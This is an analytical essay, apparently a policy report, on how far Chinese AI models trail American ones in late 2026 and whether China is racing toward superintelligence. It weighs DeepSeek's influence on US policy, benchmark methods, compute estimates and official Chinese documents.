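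None of this casts doubt on the main result. METR, which is not a government body, found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models similar to the best models of late 2024. CAISI has also reported results that favor DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) found the newer model cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

The evaluation shows that DeepSeek had not overtaken the American companies eight months after the alarm over R1, though some of that alarm had implied it might. It can't show that people were wrong about R1 in January, because CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models that were mostly newer than R1. By then, the officials had gone from talking of a wake-up call to boasting of dominance, but their policy had stayed much the same.

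### What DeepSeek caused

The dates and stated reasons rule out some of the connections people have been quick to draw between the shock and the many events that soon followed in American AI.

| Date | Event | Relation to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order and orders an AI Action Plan | came before the shock; an official later cited DeepSeek in defense of the revocation |
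| 21 January | Stargate, a $500 billion data center project | came before the shock |
| 27 January | Altman promises to bring some releases forward | a direct response, with little visible effect |
| 31 January | Altman reconsiders OpenAI's policy on open models | probably a partial cause |
| 13 March | OpenAI asks for protection from state AI laws | cited to justify an existing aim |
| 11 April | Financial Times reports shorter safety tests at OpenAI | came after the shock; no good evidence of a link |

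Stargate is the easiest case because it must have been planned before DeepSeek released R1. Trump announced the privately funded project, which would mainly supply OpenAI, one day after the release and six days before the market crash, and companies can't agree on a plan of that size overnight. DeepSeek may have made the project easier to defend afterwards. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James expected the shock to increase government support for AI, but this prediction isn't evidence that anyone spent more.

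President Trump had also revoked President Biden's AI order before the crash. Afterwards David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that DeepSeek had proved the decision right, because the Biden rules held American companies back while China had no similar restrictions. Meyer noted that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

Lawmakers and technology companies also called for stronger chip controls, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Some may have changed their minds because of DeepSeek, but Amodei had not.

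OpenAI made a more elaborate argument from DeepSeek. On 13 March 2025 its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan. He wrote that DeepSeek "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing", though he described R1's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models". He asked for federal protection from state AI laws, citing 781 bills states had proposed that year, and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. He suggested that refusing either request would help China.

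Fortune (2025) noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked for AI regulation many times before. But OpenAI had opposed California's main AI safety bill in August 2024, five months before R1, so DeepSeek gave the company a better argument for something it already wanted. Lehane's estimate of the lead was reasonable, but he did not estimate how much state safety rules would slow anyone down, so he did not show that they would have ended the lead.

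### Faster releases and shorter tests

Altman responded to R1 on the evening of the crash. He called it "an impressive model", promised that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", and added, "we will pull up some releases." The last remark is the clearest statement that DeepSeek would change the pace. He also wrote that more computing power was "more important now than ever before", so he had not accepted investors' view that frontier models had become cheap to build.

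It is hard to find a release that OpenAI brought forward. It released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but it had said in December that the model would arrive around the end of January. The full o3 is an even less convincing example, because OpenAI announced it in December 2024, before R1 came out, and didn't release it until mid-April. Some smaller products may have come out earlier than planned, but outsiders can't check that without OpenAI's original schedule.

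DeepSeek probably had more influence on OpenAI's attitude to open models. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), Altman concedes that the company needs a new open-source strategy. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models that August. Meta had offered such models for years, so DeepSeek was not the only pressure. The change did not lead to obvious haste either. In July, Altman had postponed the release, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests.

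The reports about safety testing matter most to the argument about haste. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

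Other evidence supports the report. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released it in February. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR described its tests of o3 as relatively short and limited to simple ways of running the model, and expected more effort to reveal greater abilities. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Automation could explain part of the reduction in testing time, but not why METR had so little time.

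OpenAI's safety margin probably did shrink, but DeepSeek was not clearly the reason. The Decoder and City AM name the rivals behind the rush as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all of them American. A tester quoted in Windows Central attributed it to "more demand" for the models. One retelling, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) on Investing.com, mentions DeepSeek as part of the general competition OpenAI faced. A reader who saw only that version could easily think that fear of China had cut the tests short.

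The problem was also older than R1. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that spring. Jan Leike, who led much of the company's safety research, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A comparison between GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2025 therefore can't isolate the effect of R1's release.

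DeepSeek may still have added to the pressure, since another strong competitor gives a company more reason to hurry. But when OpenAI declared a "code red" late in 2025, it was worried about Google and Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that its next model, GPT-5.2, was meant to answer concerns that it was falling behind those two. Competition among American companies was enough reason to hurry, and an accurate estimate of DeepSeek would not have removed it.

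## How far behind Chinese AI is, and how each measure can mislead

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the spring of 2026, was either two or eight months behind the best American models, depending on who measured it. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 did about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, the US government body that had tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, used different tests and, according to NIST, found V4 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

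Analysts eventually checked the missile gap by counting Soviet launchers. Nobody can count AI capability that way, so readers need to know how each estimate of China's lag was made. In late 2026, most estimates use months of lag, percentage differences in test scores, or compute.

### Months behind

Analysts can measure the lag by finding how much earlier an American model first matched a Chinese model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American model open to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

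On 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights, the same method gave only 64 days. A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, even though K3.1 Pro itself has not become worse. If a new Chinese leader arrived every 100 days, always 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would swing between 64 and 164 days and average 114. People are most alarmed on release day, when the lag is shortest, so their estimates that day understate the usual lag.

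An average over several years avoids this problem. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. But an average since 2023 would be slow to show China catching up. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

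Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their models closed, such as ByteDance with Doubao. If a closed Chinese model is better than any open one, measuring China's lag by open-weight models makes China look further behind than it is.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations. Item response theory estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

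1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each additional 200 points of ability triples its odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds.

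The same lag in months can mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. At that pace, a 4.4-month lead would let closed models handle tasks more than twice as long. If American progress speeds up, the lag in months can stay the same or shrink while the gap in ability grows.

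### Percent behind

Bloomberg Intelligence, which does research for investors, reports the gap as a percentage. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over 12 months, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported a new low of about 3 percent, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

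*最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores behind the 3 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of the higher score. But the gap is larger when measured by the points each model lost. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score, 14 percent more than the 16.6 points Anthropic's lost.

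The same seven-month lag can appear as a gap of 50 percentage points on a hard test and 3 on an easy one. CAISI's scores imply that the best American model's odds of solving a given task rose roughly ninefold in the seven months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Suppose a Chinese company now releases a model as capable as the best American model of seven months ago. On a hard test where today's best American model solves 75 percent of the problems (odds of 3 to 1), the Chinese model has a ninth of those odds, or 1 to 3, and solves 25 percent. On an easy test where the American model solves 99.6 percent (249 to 1), the Chinese model's odds are about 28 to 1, and it solves 96.5 percent.

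| Test | American model | Chinese model, seven months behind | Difference as a share of the American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 99.6% | 96.5% | 3% |
| 80 easy problems and 20 that neither can solve | 79.7% | 77.2% | 3% |
| Hard problems | 75% | 25% | 67% |

The mixed test shows why scores can bunch together well below 100, as they do on LiveBench. When many problems are easy and some are faulty or too hard for every model, few are left that can distinguish two good models.

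CAISI's results for V4 and GPT-5.5 show the same effect. On one mathematics competition, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and V4 scored 97. On PortBench, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44.

Tests near their ceiling therefore make China look closer than it is. They can also make China seem to be catching up, because the percentage gap shrinks as both countries' models approach the maximum score, even if the lag stays the same. That could explain part of the fall from 15 to 3 percent, though Chinese models also improved. The research firm SemiAnalysis tries to avoid the problem by dividing recent AI history into eras and judging open models in each by the benchmarks that defined the frontier at the time.

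Another widely quoted percentage, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, means even less. It put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. According to The Next Web (2026), the best American model had a rating of 1,503 on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The best Chinese model had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the lead between the same two models would be 8.4 percent. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small lead, but it measures what people like in an answer, which may have little to do with whether a model can do advanced research.

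### Which tests, and who chose them

Companies can train their models on public test questions or report only the tests on which they do well. American companies can do this too, so it distorts the measured gap only if Chinese companies do it more or gain more from it. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and the evidence suggests that open models do gain more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

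V4 fits this pattern. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it only 2.2 months behind on another Artificial Analysis index, close to the result of DeepSeek's own tests. CAISI's eight-month estimate came from a suite that included two sets of problems V4 was unlikely to have seen. CAISI had also committed to the suite in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 did well.

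The measured gap also depends on which subjects an index covers. Chinese companies are particularly strong in coding, so an index that gives more weight to coding will generally show a smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to 6 percent in the month that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming work over many steps.

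CAISI's choice probably has the opposite effect. It gives cybersecurity a fifth of the total weight, and it estimated V4's score on the cyber benchmark at 32 percent, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's researchers also find a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model on these tests, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. Cybersecurity may deserve the extra weight if the concern is military power, but a reader who wants to know how well a model drafts contracts should give it less.

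CAISI also limited how much text each model could produce in its tests of extended work. This makes the comparison fairer on cost, but it could lower the score of a model that reaches good answers by working longer. Tests in English may also understate Chinese models' abilities. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks, though he conceded that they were weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools.

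### The alarm over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models yet. The day after the launch, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

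Others made claims almost as strong. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Fedasiuk told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

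The alarm had a real basis, because K3 was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder. Fable 5 was only 37 days older than K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol seven days older, so a gap of "weeks" would have been accurate if K3 had matched them in every area.

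It had not. On 17 July, one day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 was about as capable as two earlier American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 finished just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, K3 ranked first at automating work in business software. It came second on a private test of long office projects, so its good results did not come only from familiar public questions.

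The gap was much wider on harder problems. K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90 percent. An easier mathematics test would have shown a much smaller gap.

Tests of cyberattack skill gave a similar result. A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on tests by the British and American governments. In one, K3 attacked a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never used a flaw to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of success, while the best American models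 did so with an average of 20 flaws.

The two institutes called these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. The institutes had also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An outsider seeking help with a cyberattack would therefore have found less difference between K3 and the American models than the test scores suggest. K3 was weaker than the American models, but it still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

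In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind overall and probably six. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because testers had run it at maximum effort. Raschka later used the index scores to calculate a lag of 95 days. He dates the model from the release of its weights, so if Moonshot released them on 27 July as planned, the lag at launch was about 84 days.

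The people alarmed in July therefore overestimated K3's general ability, while the older estimate of 6 to 12 months had probably left some people too relaxed. As with R1 eighteen months earlier, opinion went from underestimating Chinese AI to overestimating it within days. The main error this time was treating the few tests on which K3 led as a measure of its general ability.

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, a month less than K3 had been. Two releases are too few to show whether China is catching up, and by early December the lag was again about as long as K3's had been. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Comparing only open-weight models would therefore have put China about three months ahead, which is a poor guide to the countries' overall positions because most of the leading American models are closed.

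### Copied abilities and unreleased models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that distills an American model can reproduce some of its abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled". The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain why K3 was weak at cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refuse to write attacks for outsiders, because their outputs would then include no attacks to learn from.

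It is hard to say how much Chinese progress comes from distillation. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that distillation explains most of it. He points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. This shows that China has many capable researchers, but the companies that employ them could still copy. He also points out that most AI companies distill both their own models and their competitors'. That weakens the accusation of unusual misconduct, although a company that is behind has more to gain from copying than one that is ahead.

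A distilled model's abilities are real, and anyone who downloads the model can use them. But its score overstates how well its makers could do without an American model to copy, and therefore how likely they are to take the lead. Distillation also means that a lag of several months may make the American lead look more secure than it is, because a rival that can copy each new model will not stay far behind.

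Unreleased models make the public comparison less reliable. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If American companies have stronger models in reserve, the public lag makes China look closer than it is. The US government added to this effect in 2026, when it temporarily put export controls on Fable and a related Anthropic model, Mythos, and initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Delaying an American release shortens the measured lag without any Chinese progress. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would push the estimate in the opposite direction. Outsiders can't see the unreleased models on either side.

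### Nine times the compute

The American advantage looks much larger in compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China, and describes this as a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research. A leading American AI company, however, has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Both ratios can be right if a leading company holds a smaller share of the national total in the US than in China.

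Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute would make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The speedup is smaller than the increase in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Compute has a more direct effect on how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with nine times the compute could run about nine times as many copies.

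Smuggling makes the official figures for China too low. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At $20,000 each, roughly the price implied by the earlier reports about DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, that would be 150,000 chips. If counting smuggled chips raised the Chinese total by 20 percent, a ratio of nine to one would fall to 7.5 to one. The ratio would fall by half only if there were as many uncounted chips as counted ones.

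A simple count of computing capacity may also make China look stronger than it is. Yu said that different Chinese chips often need different software, so developers spend more time adapting their models.

Compute, like the shipyard in the imaginary case of Eastland, limits what a country can build but does not show what it has built. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 with about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for a comparable model.

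A large advantage in compute therefore does not guarantee an equally large lead in models. It is better evidence of who could pull ahead later or deploy more AI.

### The estimates side by side

The highest recent figure is a forecast. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The table lists this figure with the other estimates.

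| Date | Source | Estimated gap | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months | research group that tracks AI progress |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | 2–3 months | long business career in China; wants narrower export controls |
| May 2026 | NIST (CAISI) | about 8 months | US government body |
| July 2026 | Chow | weeks | writes for a newspaper owned by Alibaba, a Chinese AI developer |
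| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | at least 4 months, probably 6 | independent commentator |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months, open against closed models | promotes open-source AI |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 3 percent | serves investors |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | 2–3 months | founding dean of a Chinese AI institute, in a state newspaper |
| October 2026 | Parrack | a few months in research; 9 to 1 in compute | argues that the US can afford to slow down |
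| November 2026 | Ahmed | could reach 9 months | technology journalist |
| December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days, open against closed models | writes and teaches about language models |

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from differences in method. Estimates of two or three months mostly come from public tests and from comparisons made in the days around a release. Estimates of six to ten months come from private tests, cybersecurity tests or averages over long periods. For the general ability of released models, three to eight months is a reasonable range for late 2026, with a wider gap on the hardest problems.

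People who estimate the gap can have interests that bias them in unexpected directions. NIST says CAISI's job includes helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", which could encourage officials either to boast of a large lead or to warn of a shrinking one. A small gap is useful to people with opposite aims. A Chinese state newspaper can present it as a national success, Graylin uses it to argue that export controls are not working, and OpenAI cited a narrowing lead in 2025 when it asked for relief from state laws. During the missile gap, Khrushchev and the US Air Force both had reasons to want a high count of Soviet missiles. Agreement between Chinese and American sources that the gap is tiny is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

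## Whether China is trying to reach superintelligent AI first

A country can be close behind in AI without trying to overtake the leader, just as the Soviet Union had a working ICBM in 1958 but decided to build only a few. Tests of Chinese models can show how far behind China is, but not whether its leaders want to reach superintelligence first.

"First" usually means first to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which would be far better at them than any person. Some American officials and executives believe that the first country to build either could dominate the others permanently.

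### The call for a new Manhattan Project

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation that the commission, which advises Congress on China, made in November 2024. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give their orders national priority. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

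The chapter has plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but this doesn't show that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has invested perhaps $197.5 billion in computer chips since 2014, and by June 2024 about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. All this would also fit a government that simply wanted a strong AI industry. The head of the Chinese company Baidu even complained that the country had too many models and that they wasted computing power. This is evidence against a race to superintelligence, because a government in such a race would presumably have merged some of them.

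On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that its almost 800 pages mention AGI only where they recommend racing to build it. Lovely also cited the 2017 plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 (about $190 billion in 2024 dollars), less than one forecast for the American market that year. That looks like an ordinary industrial goal, although a plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Beijing wants now.

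Lovely's criticism weakens Helberg's claim more than it weakens the recommendation, because Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, did not rely on evidence that China was racing. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalls telling his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. The estimators of the 1950s reasoned in much the same way when they refused to treat a lack of evidence of missile bases as evidence that there were few. Under Kuiken's assumption, almost nothing the agencies could report would be a reason to slow down.

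DeepSeek's success a few weeks before the interview seemed to prove Kuiken right, but it surprised people by showing what a company could build. Graylin writes that neither the American nor the Chinese government had known much about DeepSeek's innovations beforehand. If so, Beijing is unlikely to have been directing the work closely.

The recommendation, like Ruhl's case for the atomic bomb, also depends on how much harm the program might do. When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. The commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, was more worried about complacency. In the published interview, neither compared the risk of losing control of AGI with the risk of China getting it first.

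The idea of a Chinese Manhattan Project also predates the report. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched one for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

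By March 2026 the commission's own staff were describing China differently. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper by one of its policy analysts, finds that China hopes to lead through widespread use and steady improvement of AI rather than through a single breakthrough model. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China prefers this strategy or has settled for it because it lacks chips.

### What a national race would look like

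The Manhattan Project was a secret, government-directed effort that concentrated scarce materials and scientists on a definite goal. By analogy, a Chinese race to superintelligence would have a stated goal, concentrated compute, state direction and secrecy.

Two of these signs conflict, since a government with a secret program would not announce its goal. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that a government is not racing. Suppose a racing government would announce its goal half the time, any other government never would, and the initial chance of a race was 50 percent. Hearing no announcement would lower that chance only to 33 percent. Compute is harder to hide. If outsiders would have a 90 percent chance of noticing a racing government gathering chips, seeing no sign of it would lower the chance of a race from 50 percent to 9 percent.

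The 90 percent detection rate is a guess, and it would be too high if China could reach superintelligence with a small, well-hidden group of machines. But the example shows why the location of the chips should count for more than the wording of policies.

### What Beijing has said

China's main AI policy is about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It covers many areas, including farm machinery, elder care and courses for students, but does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

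A follow-up manufacturing policy, also translated by CSET, plans for industry to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had set the same direction at a study session that April. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the official account, whose title stresses self-reliance, applications and "orderly development".

However, China could still race to build superintelligence under AI Plus. The policy supports research on several routes to better models, along with Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters. A government would need all of these to build superintelligence, but it would also need them to make chatbots cheaper.

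The official language changed slightly in March 2026, when China's new Five-Year Plan included an intention to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer. "Explore" is a weaker commitment than the percentage targets in AI Plus, and the term for "general artificial intelligence" is ambiguous. Luong explains that the Chinese term puts "general" before "artificial" and that official documents use it for AI with broad abilities, without equating those abilities with human intelligence. English translators render it as either "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", so the same line can read as a plan for versatile software or for AGI.

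These documents are good evidence of what ministries and provinces have orders to do, but much poorer evidence of what President Xi Jinping and a few colleagues want, and they would probably omit a secret or military program. Public statements have the same weakness. In September 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development of AI and warned against "vicious competition". In the remarks quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), he did not say whether China was trying to build superintelligence.

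China's published priorities have been consistent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, found that after DeepSeek released R1, China put more emphasis on economic growth, wider use of AI and self-sufficiency, and began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. Its policies showed no sign that R1 had persuaded Beijing to race to build superintelligent AI.

### Where the chips and money go

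Chinese spending does not look like an attempt to reach superintelligence first either. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese total at $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure. Among 2025 models with public figures, the largest American one took about 33 times as much computation to train as the largest Chinese one.

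A poorer country could still race by pooling its AI chips, but the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do so, according to Transformer. Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and others have their own chips and compete for the same customers.

The best counterevidence is a national network that would pool computing power from data centers across the country. By June 2024 the government had put about $6.2 billion into a related program to build data centers in western China, and other investors had added more than $28.4 billion. The network could make it easier for the state to take over computing power later. But its purpose so far is to give more users access, and the commission noted problems with demand and with delays in sending data over long distances. Those delays matter particularly in training, when thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

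China's investment in chips is also ambiguous evidence. It began in 2014, years before ChatGPT, and much of the new production consists of older types of chip for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. The investment shows that China wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers, which would help in a race to superintelligence but is worth doing anyway.

Beijing's choices between self-sufficiency and speed are a better test. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies get approval to buy them, and Graylin reported in the spring of 2026 that apparently none had been sold. A government that expected the race to end within two or three years would want those chips at once, while one preparing for a contest lasting decades might accept the delay to build up its own chip industry. The episode is therefore evidence against a sprint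 but not against a long-term ambition.

There is also little secrecy. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models and describe their methods in detail. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. There are some signs of caution, however. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States.

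Chinese companies' open release of their models is weaker evidence of the state's aims than it seems, because the companies have commercial reasons for it. Graylin explains that Alibaba released models to attract customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek to attract researchers. But the government could have stopped the releases, and it probably would have if it thought the models were close to a decisive weapon.

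### Companies that want AGI

The strongest evidence for a race comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in autumn 2025 Alibaba also publicly embraced superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice about an NBC News article, presents this as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

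Transformer answers that these companies spend a fraction of what their Western rivals do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a small budget doesn't show that a company wants little, because it may be all the company can afford. DeepSeek's chief executive had also complained about the chip bans.

Some Chinese scientists also favor a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao argue that AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, China's investment in robots and factories could lead to AGI, and an American analyst who looked only for giant data centers would miss it. CSET's 2022 study *China's Advanced AI Research* warned that advances might take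 unrecognizable forms. There is no sign of a crash program in robotics aimed at AGI, but analysts have looked for one less carefully.

### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case that China is not racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he claims that the story of a US–China race began as a fiction. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

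In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target. Most of their influential advisers think that today's methods are promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. In an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

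Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about investment is his strongest, because the evidence on chips and spending independently supports it. His argument about who spreads the story that China is trying to reach superintelligent AI first is weaker, because the story could be true no matter who promotes it. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that US-associated actors "almost entirely" constructed and promoted it. Transformer's article makes many of the same points, but it is not independent support, since its author wrote the paper it is based on with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

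The idea of an AI race also exists in China. Chinese commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" in 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player at the board game Go. In *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a discussion at the Washington think tank Brookings, a speaker named Edelman says people in both countries use the idea for their own purposes, and that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

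### If China changed its mind

AlphaGo's victory also shows how quickly Chinese policy can change. AlphaGo won in May 2017, and the government published its plan to lead the world in AI two months later. Graylin, who thinks Washington exaggerates the state's role, accepts that Beijing can direct Chinese companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke claim only that China is "not presently" racing.

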